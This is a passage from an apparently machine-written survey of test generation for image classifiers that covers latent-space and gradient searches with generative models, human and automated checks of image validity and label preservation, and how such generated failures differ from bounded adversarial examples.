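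Binary search needs few classifier evaluations, but it is only sure to find the first point where the predicted label changes if the label changes just once. If the prediction changed from 4 to 9 at λ = 0.2, back to 4 at 0.3, and to 9 again at 0.6, the search could settle on 0.6 and miss the change at 0.2.

Some seeds never lead to an acceptable pair, so the number of seeds a search needs also matters. Merabishvili and colleagues found that they needed fewer seeds if they moved the latent codes part of the way towards the generator's average code, which makes images more typical and less varied. When they adjusted the size of this move for each seed, they needed 161 seeds instead of 504 to collect 25 candidate pairs on MNIST, and 169 instead of 431 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the number fell only from 275 to 255.

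*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents Latte, a tool that searches without repeated steps. Latte encodes a seed image and a set of images from other classes, which it uses as anchors. It takes one step of a set length from the seed towards each anchor, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes, and decodes those entries into an image. The classifier labels each image once, and Latte compares that label with the one the classifier gave the seed. This comparison needs no true label, so Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as proof of an error.

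### Following the classifier's gradients

Most of the guided searches described so far use only the classifier's outputs. A tester who has the network itself can also calculate its gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would alter the output. If the generator is also a neural network, the tester can continue the calculation back through the image to the latent vector.

Speth and colleagues use this to improve random samples from a VAE. At each of 20 iterations, their program moves every number in the latent vector by 0.05 in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, while keeping each number within 0.5 of its starting value. The failure rates of the two MNIST classifiers rose from 0.21% to 15% and from 0.32% to 24%. Those of the traffic-sign classifiers rose from 7.78% to 76% and from 1.74% to 44%. The search took about five milliseconds per image on an ordinary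 graphics card. However, they could not train the VAE to produce sharp images for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so they could not test a classifier on it.

HyNeA (HyperNet Adaptation), which Weissl and colleagues released in January 2026, applies gradients to diffusion models. It borrows its structure from ControlNet, in which a trainable copy of some of the diffusion model's layers adjusts the signals inside the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The copy's outputs pass through connections whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first.

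HyNeA does without ControlNet's training set of images paired with instructions, because the classifier's response provides the training signal. For each test, the program generates an image from random noise, checks that the classifier recognises the requested class, and chooses a wrong class as the target. It then adjusts the copied layers to reduce

$$L = \|X' - X\| - \log c_t$$

where ‖X′ − X‖ is the pixel distance between the new image and the original, and c_t is the classifier's confidence in the target class. The first term keeps the picture close to where it began. The second falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as the confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.50. The program works out the gradient of L through the classifier and all the denoising steps, updates the copied layers, and generates the image again, until the classifier fails. The whole adaptation starts afresh for the next test. "Dataset-free",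 the developers' term for this, refers only to the missing instructions, since the diffusion model itself still has to learn from a large set of images.

Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers. HyNeA caused a failure every time, always with the intended wrong label. Mimicry succeeded in 82% to 95% of its attempts, and 12% to 52% of its images received a label that was neither the original class nor its closest rival. Maryam and colleagues' algorithm also caused a failure every time, but it does not target a particular wrong class.

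HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 classifier evaluations to find each failure, compared with roughly 2,500 for Mimicry and 280 to 700 for the genetic algorithm. The difference in time was much smaller, with HyNeA averaging 64 to 98 seconds per failure and Mimicry 109 to 121. Each HyNeA evaluation took about four seconds because it involved running the diffusion model and computing its gradients, while each Mimicry evaluation took about 0.04 seconds.

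On a classifier of facial attributes such as glasses or smiles, HyNeA again succeeded every time and the genetic algorithm succeeded 47% of the time. Mimicry succeeded only 1% of the time because its generator could not produce a face with a requested attribute to use as a target. HyNeA was about four times slower than Mimicry on this task. It is also sensitive to its learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the layers. At very low rates it took up to 20 minutes per image, and high rates visibly damaged the picture.

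These comparisons favour HyNeA somewhat. It used a newer generator than either of the other methods, and Mimicry ran with HyNeA's objectives instead of its own and with less than a fifth of its original budget. The results support the conclusion that gradients greatly reduce the number of evaluations, but it is unclear how much of the higher success rate comes from the search method and how much from the better generator.

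### What each method needs from the classifier

The choice of method depends first on what information the tester can get from the classifier. A company that sells access to a classifier over the internet may return only a label, which rules out most guided searches. Normally, only the developers or someone with a copy of the network can compute gradients.

| Method | Needs from the classifier | Classifier evaluations |
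|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (*Manifold-based Test Generation*) | Labels | About 300 per failure on MNIST, 12 on Fashion-MNIST |
| Latte (Duan and colleagues) | Labels | One per anchor, plus one for the seed |
| SINVAD (Kang and colleagues) | Labels | Up to 15,000 per image in the comparison with Mimicry |
| Binary search (Merabishvili and colleagues) | Confidences to choose the rival, then labels | One per halving, for each rival |
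| Genetic algorithm (Maryam and colleagues) | Confidences | Up to 6,250 per seed; 280 to 700 on average on ImageNet |
| Mimicry (Weißl and colleagues) | Confidences | Up to 15,000 per image; about 2,500 in the comparison with HyNeA |
| Latent gradient search (Speth and colleagues) | Gradients | About 20 per image |
| HyNeA (Weissl and colleagues) | Gradients | 17 to 25 on average on ImageNet |

The number of evaluations matters most when each one costs money or when the provider limits them. If the tester has a local copy of the classifier, running the generator usually takes most of the time.

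### What a failure count measures

With random sampling, once people have removed the faulty images, the share of failures estimates how often the classifier errs on the generator's images. With a guided search, it measures how often the search can get from a correctly classified image to one the classifier gets wrong, within a set budget. Maryam and colleagues report failures from 99 out of 99 seeds, which means their search succeeded from every starting image. This is not a 100% error rate, since the classifier got the seeds themselves right.

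That figure depends heavily on the tester's settings. With the smaller starting step, the same search found only 4 failures on the same classifier and 99 seeds. Speth and colleagues found a failure rate of 49% for one traffic-sign classifier when each latent number could move by 0.25, and 91% when it could move by 1. A search with enough freedom will nearly always find a failure, so neither percentage is the classifier's true failure rate.

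The count also leaves out seed images that the classifier gets wrong before any search. Maryam and colleagues' program discards them, although random sampling would record them. For teddy bears, it discarded 86 of the VAE's 100 seeds. Many were probably just poor images, but any real classifier errors among them went uncounted.

Because the search stops at the first error, each seed contributes at most one failure, which tends to lie just past the boundary, like the image with a fitness of −0.02. The search does not check whether the classifier would be wrong with high confidence a little further along, or how much of the latent space the error covers. The count also doesn't measure how many separate weaknesses the classifier has, since 99 failures could all come from the same one. *Manifold-based Test Generation* partly deals with repeats by dropping any failure whose latent vector is too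 close to an earlier one with the same label. Speth and colleagues instead group failing vectors into clusters, which a person can inspect for a common cause.

Counts are more useful for comparisons when the generator, settings and budget stay the same. Speth and colleagues ran 2,000 searches for each traffic sign and found failures in 99.9% of the searches for "bicycles crossing" but only 2.6% for "no entry", a plain sign with a distinctive design. Kang and colleagues ran their search 1,000 times for each pair of digits and counted how often it could turn one into the other. They then trained a series of classifiers, each with more of the 0 and 1 labels deliberately mixed up. The search's success rate for that pair rose steadily with the share of mixed labels, while the error rate on the ordinary test set hardly changed until the mixing was severe.

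## Does a generated image still show what its label says?

A search program reports a failure whenever the classifier's label differs from the expected one, but the fault may lie in the generated image. Riccio and Tonella therefore check each image for validity and label preservation. Validity has the meaning described earlier, so a clear 1 is valid even if the tester wanted a 7. Label preservation requires the image to still show the class the tester wanted. A failure counts against the classifier only if the image has both properties.

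Neither property requires realism, but Weissl and colleagues doubt that cartoon-like images are good tests, even when the object is identifiable. They ask people to rate realism separately. A classifier that mislabels a cartoon pizza has still made an error, but the error may not matter to a user who will only give it photographs.

### Why failures are often the generator's

A generator that rarely draws the wrong thing can still cause most of the reported failures. Suppose it makes 10,000 images labelled 7, of which 100 actually show a 1, and the classifier is 99% accurate on both digits. The classifier gets 99 of the 9,900 real 7s wrong. It also correctly identifies 99 of the 1s, but the program records these as failures because the images are labelled 7. Half of the reported failures are false. If the classifier's accuracy rises to 99.9%, there are about 10 real failures and about 100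 false ones, so 91% are false.

Guided searches probably make this worse. The genetic algorithm described earlier looks for images that lower the classifier's confidence in the expected class. Turning the 7 into a proper 1 lowers that confidence just as well as finding a 7 that the classifier misclassifies, and it may be easier when the classifier is good. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of their own that fits this reasoning, in which failures found in a high-quality system were more likely to be invalid than those found in a low-quality one.

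### Five tools and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella's study, which set out the problem, compared five tools for generating tests. Two change pixels directly. DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. SINVAD searches the latent space of a generative model, and Feature Perturbations, the method from *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, alters the signals inside the generator's early layers.

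Each tool produced 100 failures for MNIST, 100 for the house numbers in SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent photographs. The researchers hired 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image belonged to none. The researchers dropped an image if the two disagreed about whether it was valid.

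In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
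| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

SINVAD's house numbers show why checking validity alone is not enough. The assessors agreed about the validity of 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of those 74 valid, which gives the 90%. But only about six of the 67 still showed the digit SINVAD had started from. The rest looked like house numbers with other digits, so the classifier's changed answer may well have been correct.

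Some of that loss may have come from assessors misreading the images. DLFuzz only adds faint noise to real photographs, which should hardly ever turn one digit into another, yet assessors read the intended digit in only half of its valid SVHN images. SVHN pictures are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so assessors probably misread a fair number of them. The results do not include a comparison with unaltered house numbers, which would have shown how many. But misreading is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 50% to 9%.

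The ImageNet figures are much weaker evidence. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 images, so the 60% is six of those 10. The study also used a single starting class per dataset, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet. A 5 needs only a short extra stroke to become a 6, and images generated from other classes may match their labels more or less often.

Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not clamp values inside the generator to the range seen during training. The later genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues does clamp them, but their results show that this does not fully solve the problem.

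### How many failures remain after people check them

Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge the failures from their comparison of VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, again with two people per image. With the larger mutation step, the diffusion model produced 87 failures on MNIST. People judged 35 of those images valid, and only 12 of the 35 still showed the intended digit. Reporting that the search succeeded from all 87 seeds would be accurate but misleading, because only 12 of the failures (14%) are confirmed classifier errors.

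The pizza results were far better. The diffusion model produced 73 failures. People judged all 73 images valid, and 63 of them (86%) still showed a pizza. The table gives the counts for every generator at the larger step.

| Data | Generator | Failures | Valid | Valid with label kept | Share of failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
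| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
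| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Over all 15 rows, 363 of the 1,104 failures passed both checks, or about a third. The checks also change which generator looks best. On SVHN, the diffusion model had the most failures and the fewest usable ones. On CIFAR-10 it had 37 usable failures and the GAN had 5, which is about seven times as many. (The paper's text gives 32 times, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.)

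These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella. When assessors disagreed about an image, Maryam and colleagues kept it in the total but did not count it as valid. Under that rule, SINVAD's house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study would have been 67% valid instead of 90%. Some of the disputed images may have been good tests, so the true share of usable failures could be somewhat higher than the table shows.

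Maryam and colleagues found that a larger mutation step did not consistently damage more images. For pizzas from the diffusion model, the small step produced 65 usable failures and the large step 63. For house numbers from the same model, the large step raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 but reduced the number of usable ones from 15 to 4, so a tester who chose the step size by counting failures would have chosen the worse setting.

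For GANs and diffusion models, "label kept" is also a less reliable measure of what the search changed, because the starting image may not have matched its label. The VAE searches started from labelled real images, but the GAN and diffusion searches started from generated images that only the classifier had checked. If the generator produced a poor 7 and the classifier still classified it as a 7, people would later reject the result however little the search had changed it.

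Weissl and colleagues ran the newest of these human studies for HyNeA, their gradient method for diffusion models. They showed people failures from ten ImageNet classes and asked whether the intended object was present, with "unsure" as an option. They also asked for a realism rating, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Label kept | Realism | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
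| Genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large, and it makes sense because HyNeA penalises every change to the pixels. But only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The genetic algorithm's 46% is especially unreliable because it comes from judgements of only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears.

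### Can software do the checking?

To save on human assessors, researchers have tried to automate the check. The usual approach is to train a VAE on the classifier's training images and see how well it rebuilds each new image. For an image x, the reconstruction error is

$$r(x) = \left\|x - \text{decoder}(\text{encoder}(x))\right\|^2$$

A VAE trained on digits should rebuild a digit well and a shoe badly. The validator rejects an image if its reconstruction error r(x) is above some threshold, and the main design problem is choosing that threshold.

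SelfOracle, a validator originally designed for self-driving systems, needs only the training images. It computes their reconstruction errors, fits a gamma distribution to those errors, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary images would have errors above it. Riccio and Tonella set that share to 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) describe a validator called DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, so the program can calculate how probable the original image is under the reconstruction. To find the threshold, they also needed images that the validator should reject, and for MNIST they used the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines the share of accepted images that are digits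 with the share of digits that are accepted.

DAIV separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99 out of 1. When Dola and colleagues applied it to the output of three tools that do not use generative models, it classified an average of 42% of the tests as invalid. They then added the VAE's probability estimate to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search towards images with higher estimates. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check validity, so the gain shows that more images passed the VAE's check, and people might have judged those images differently.

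#### How well validators agree with people

Riccio and Tonella found that the two validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time on average, and they call this a good match. But the assessors accepted most of the images, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often, about 88% of the time if the study's counts are averaged in the same way.

A validator needs to catch bad images, but SelfOracle caught only 29 of the 95 images that people agreed in rejecting. All 29 were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers. SelfOracle rejected nearly every image of that kind, including 46 that people could read. It did worse than guessing on DeepXplore's MNIST images, rejecting 60 digits that people accepted and accepting all 18 images that people rejected. DeepXplore had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and a blank image is presumably easy for a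 VAE to rebuild.

The readable digits that SelfOracle rejected had a different problem. MNIST digits always have a black background, and DeepXplore's changes often left it partly grey. People ignore the background when they judge which digit an image shows, but SelfOracle's VAE measures how closely the pixels resemble the training data, so a grey background counts as highly unusual.

#### Why photographs are harder

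With photographs, the validators make the opposite mistake and accept almost everything. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 20 of SINVAD's images, while people agreed with each other on ten and accepted only six of those. Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild nearly every kind of edge, texture and patch of colour. It can then rebuild a jumble of fur, wheels and leaves as well as a real dog, because each small patch resembles patches in the training images even though the whole makes no sense.

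DAIV also needs a set of images to reject. Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces, which are not supposed to resemble ImageNet's classes. But the VAE rebuilt many of the faces well too, so the two sets of scores overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

Models that assign a probability to the whole image have a related weakness. Dola and colleagues point out that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles can give house numbers a higher probability than it gives images like those it was trained on, so a probability threshold would accept the house numbers. They restricted their experiments to MNIST and SVHN because generative models trained on those sets do not have this problem, so their good results are weak evidence that the method works on richer images.

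The verdict also depends on which generative model checks the image. Dola and colleagues repeated their tests with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images on three of four MNIST classifiers and under 1% on the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of these images. But in Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. An "invalid" verdict from these programs is therefore better read as "unlike the training data".

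#### The label problem remains

Even a perfect validator of this type would not check label preservation. A VAE rebuilds a clear 1 equally well whether the tester asked for a 1 or a 7. Maryam and colleagues left automatic validators out of their study partly for this reason. Researchers still use them alongside people. *XMutant* (2025), a paper on another test generator, uses SelfOracle but also asks human assessors which digit they see. An image counts as valid if they see any digit, but as label-preserving only if they see the intended one.

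Another common approach is to measure how much an image differs from its seed. Duan and colleagues compare the two images in a space of learned features, because they recognise that an apparent failure may come from a change in meaning. A small distance makes such a change less likely but does not rule it out. For example, closing the loop at the top of a 4 changes very few pixels but can turn it into a 9.

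Duan and colleagues also use a test that doesn't need an expected label. They give the same image to two classifiers and report a failure if the answers differ. If the image clearly shows one class, at least one classifier must be wrong, even if that class isn't the one the tester asked for. The image still has to be valid, and the test misses every case where both classifiers give the same wrong answer.

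In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine software with human judgement. Their industrial partner checks power-grid equipment from photographs and wanted to add artificial snow, fog and rain to its test images. Sometimes the snow hid the equipment so well that even an expert could not have spotted a fault. Their program compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, including VAE reconstruction error, and a simple classifier uses the results to judge whether the alteration is acceptable. When the classifier's confidence is too low, a person judges a batch of the uncertain pairs, and the classifier learns from the answers before reclassifying the rest.

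This method averaged 97% accuracy on two datasets. Even without the human loop, using many measures was 15 percentage points more accurate than using VAE error alone. But the method needs many labelled examples to begin with, and the comparisons used 25% to 75% of each dataset to supply them. It also judges every image against an original. That suits changes such as added snow, but Ghobari and colleagues did not test it on latent searches, where the starting image may itself be bad.

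To estimate how many failures are real, people need to inspect only a random sample. Suppose a search returns 1,000 failures and people confirm 36 out of a random 100. The best estimate is that 360 are real, with a margin of error of roughly 90. This is enough for comparing two classifiers, but not for choosing images to show a developer, because the tester still doesn't know which of the other 900 are real.

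### Staying close to the average image

Instead of filtering out bad images afterwards, a tester can try to produce fewer of them. One way is truncation, the move towards StyleGAN's average code that also reduced the number of seeds needed in the binary search:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here w is the original code, w̄ is the average, and ψ (psi) is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 all the codes would be identical. At ψ = 0.6 the new code keeps 60% of the original's distance from the average, so if one number in the code is 2.5 and its average is 0.5, it becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7. The generator handles codes near the average best, so lowering ψ tends to make the images cleaner as well as less varied.

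Merabishvili and colleagues measured both effects. For each setting, they collected 25 images that changed the classifier's label and passed the automatic checks. Two annotators then answered one question about each image: "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A "no" could therefore mean that the image was a scribble or that it showed a digit of another class.

Without truncation, the annotators accepted 11 of the 25 MNIST images (44%) and rejected the other 14, although these had passed the automatic checks. At ψ = 0.6, the annotators accepted 20 (80%), but the accepted images were about a fifth less varied. The average difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

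The improvement on MNIST is probably real, but 0.6 may not be the best setting. With 25 images, an observed 44% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 65%. The number of accepted images also went up and down as ψ fell: 12 at 0.9, 16 at 0.8, 14 at 0.7, 20 at 0.6 and 17 at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the number rose only from 13 to 17. On Fashion-MNIST the annotators had already accepted 23 without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

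When Merabishvili and colleagues adjusted ψ separately for each seed, the annotators accepted 15 of the 25 MNIST images, fewer than with ψ fixed at 0.6. But the accepted images were more varied (0.252) than with any fixed setting, so adjusting ψ for each seed may be better when variety matters more than the share of usable images.

Truncation can expose classifier errors without mixing classes. In one MNIST example, the annotators rejected the untruncated image, although the classifier gave it the requested label. At ψ = 0.55, people could read the image, but the classifier mislabeled it. A program that used the classifier to approve the starting image would have accepted the unreadable version.

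## How does a counterfeit differ from an adversarial example?

An adversarial example starts as a real image that a classifier labels correctly. Someone then alters it so slightly that people hardly notice, but the classifier gets it wrong. A misclassified counterfeit also shows one thing while the classifier labels it as another, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ mainly in how far the image may depart from a known starting point, which affects the faults each can reveal.

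### Measuring a small change

Let x₀ be the original image and x the altered one, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An adversarial example must satisfy ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small fixed bound. The bars stand for a norm, which combines the pixel differences into one number. The most common norm, L∞, is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Typical L∞ bounds are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

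Suppose a program changes every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.1. The largest change to any pixel is 0.1, so the image stays within a bound of 0.1 even though all 784 pixels are different. Now suppose the digit is a plain 1, a white bar 20 pixels tall and 3 wide on a black background, and the program moves it one pixel to the right. Twenty pixels on the left edge turn black and twenty on the right turn white. The largest change is now 1, ten times the bound, but any reader sees the same digit. (In real MNIST digits the edges are partly grey, so the largest change is slightly less than 1.) The shift is also the larger change in L2 norm, at 6.3 compared with 2.8. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) point out more generally in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that slight shifts and rotations, which people regard as meaningless, often change the pixels a lot.

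A tiny change can have a large effect because a classifier adds up evidence from many pixels. Song and colleagues repeat an early explanation in which the score is roughly a weighted sum. Suppose the right class's lead over its rival is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, each change reduces the lead by 0.005. The total reduction is 3.92, enough to overturn the lead of 3 that "cat" had over "dog" in the softmax example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by only about 0.14.

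The attacker uses the classifier's gradients to find the harmful directions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

The bound also ensures that an adversarial example's original label is still correct, because a 7 with an invisible change is still a 7. Nothing similar guarantees that a counterfeit's label is correct.

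### Dropping the bound

Song and colleagues define both kinds of error in a way that makes their relation exact. Let f(x) be the classifier's label, o(x) the label that people would give, T a set of test images, and O the set of images that people can label. The ordinary adversarial examples are

$$A_p = \{x \in O : \text{some } x_0 \in T \text{ has } \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x_0) = o(x_0) = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

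In words, the altered image lies close to a test image that the classifier gets right, people give both the same label, and the classifier gets the altered one wrong. Song and colleagues call the wider set *unrestricted adversarial examples*:

$$A_u = \{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Every image in the first set satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the only condition for the second, so the first set lies inside the second. But if a classifier misclassifies the shifted 1, and no test image lies within ε of it, the shifted 1 belongs only to the second set. The second set includes every valid counterfeit and every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, so readers can no longer infer much about where an image came from when it is called "adversarial".

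Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, define an adversarial attack as a subtle alteration of the input, but also apply the term to images they find by searching a GAN's latent space from random vectors, with no original to alter. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require an original even for unrestricted adversarial examples, so a counterfeit made from scratch does not count as one. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes by purpose, separating generators that model natural variation from those that produce images to fool a network, but a guided search for counterfeits does both. Because these definitions differ, it is worth checking whether a paper that reports "adversarial" failures bounded the pixel changes.

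### What a guarantee against small changes covers

The difference matters most for classifiers that come with a mathematical guarantee. Song and colleagues tested two such classifiers for MNIST. The guarantees meant that changes of at most 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on no more than 35.0% of images for the weaker classifier and 5.8% for the stronger one.

The researchers generated 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier. The search started from a random latent vector and adjusted it to make the classifier under test favour a wrong digit, while keeping the vector near its starting point and the auxiliary classifier confident in the intended digit. Staying near the random starting point also kept the images varied, because otherwise the search might have ended at the same image every time.

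People read 86.6% of the images for the weaker classifier as the intended digit, and 88.8% of those for the stronger one. Each classifier got all of its images wrong. For the digit 1, the shares were only 48% and 57%, so about half of the supposed errors on 1s were on images that weren't clearly 1s.

These results are consistent with the guarantees. A guarantee of this kind means that every image within 0.1 of a particular image at every pixel gets the same label as that image. It covers only a small box around each certified image, and a newly drawn 7 with a different slant will usually lie far outside all of these boxes. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the defence, because they considered a different kind of attack.

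The percentages also measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much worse the classifier is than its guarantee suggests. A small change could cause errors on at most 5.8% of existing images. The search kept only images that the classifier got wrong, and 88.8% of those were legible digits. The search can therefore find many legible digits that the classifier gets wrong, but the 88.8% doesn't measure how common such digits are in ordinary handwriting.

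An attacker could also cause more errors by raising the pixel bound. Song and colleagues raised it to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, and an ordinary attack then succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. The resulting digits looked obviously altered. When annotators saw one next to a real digit, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. They picked out the generated digits less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, but still far more than the 50% expected from guessing.

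Newer generators still have this problem. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to judge ImageNet pictures that six unrestricted attacks had altered, three by changing colours and three with diffusion models. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. This matters less for a tester, who only needs people to agree on what the image shows, than for an attacker who has to avoid notice.

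### Leaving the data manifold or moving along it

The pixel bound describes how far an image moves, but the direction matters too. The data manifold, the region of meaningful images, has far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel combinations. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite estimates of about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100 and 45 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 pixel values, so pixel space has about a hundred times as many independent directions as the manifold. The manifold is roughly like a sheet of paper in a room, and an image can slide along the sheet or lift off it.

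Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples stay on the manifold of legitimate images or leave it. They built a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Because a program drew every letter from known settings, they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and then searched the settings for the legitimate letter closest to each adversarial example.

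The closest letter was nearly always the original image, so the distance from the manifold was about as large as the whole change. This means the change ran almost at right angles to the manifold. At 45 degrees, the distance would have been only about 71% of the change. The results were similar on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where the researchers approximated the manifold from the 50 nearest images.

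The right angle is not very surprising, because the search for the closest letter kept the typeface and letter fixed and varied only six settings in a space of 784 pixels. A random change would also have more than 99% of its length outside a flat six-dimensional surface in that space. The measurement shows that ordinary attacks do not follow the manifold, but not that they leave it more directly than random noise does.

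Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. If a well-trained classifier has almost no error anywhere on the manifold near an image, then moving along the manifold hardly changes the error. The direction in which the error grows fastest must then be perpendicular to the manifold, and gradient attacks follow that direction. This argument depends on the classifier being right everywhere nearby on the manifold, but counterfeit tests are meant to find places on the manifold where it is wrong.

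Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation of why such a short step is enough. In their model, training first pulls the boundary between two classes close to the whole manifold, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. The nearest image of the other class may be far away along the manifold, but the boundary is only a tiny step away at right angles to the manifold. This would also explain why adversarial changes look like random specks rather than features of the other class. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that extra dimensions outside the manifold make a simple type of two-layer network more vulnerable to such changes without reducing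 its accuracy on ordinary data.

### Errors along the manifold

Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold. For the real datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class, encoded a test image as ten latent numbers, and used gradients to change each number by at most 0.3. The changes to the image had an obvious meaning, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

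Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images to learn what kind of error the search along the manifold finds. With more training images, a classifier made fewer mistakes on the held-out test set, and the search succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary adversarial attacks hardly changed. They conclude that errors along the manifold are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new images from its usual source. This experiment is stronger evidence than the right angle, because the two kinds of error responded differently to additional training images.

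Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, found a similar pattern using a different method. They compared five classifiers on each of three tasks, some trained ordinarily and some trained to resist small pixel changes. Classifiers that resisted latent changes better tended to be the more accurate ones rather than the ones that resisted pixel changes better.

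Song and colleagues interpret their own images differently, attributing both kinds of error to covariate shift. The two views are partly compatible, because each misclassified digit may be one that somebody could have written, while a guided search collects far more of these rare digits than an ordinary sample would.

### Starting from a real image

Some methods combine features of both kinds. They start from a real image, as an adversarial attack does, but limit the change in the latent space instead of the pixels. Zhao and colleagues introduced an early version in 2017. They trained a GAN with generator G and a second network, the inverter I, which turns a real image x into a latent vector. They then looked for

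$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

This is the latent vector closest to the original image's vector, I(x), that produces an image the classifier labels differently. The program drew 5,000 random vectors close to I(x), turned them into images and ran the classifier on each. If no label changed, it widened the search range by 0.01 and tried again. Another version, which started with a wide range and narrowed it, took about a quarter of the time. Neither version needed gradients.

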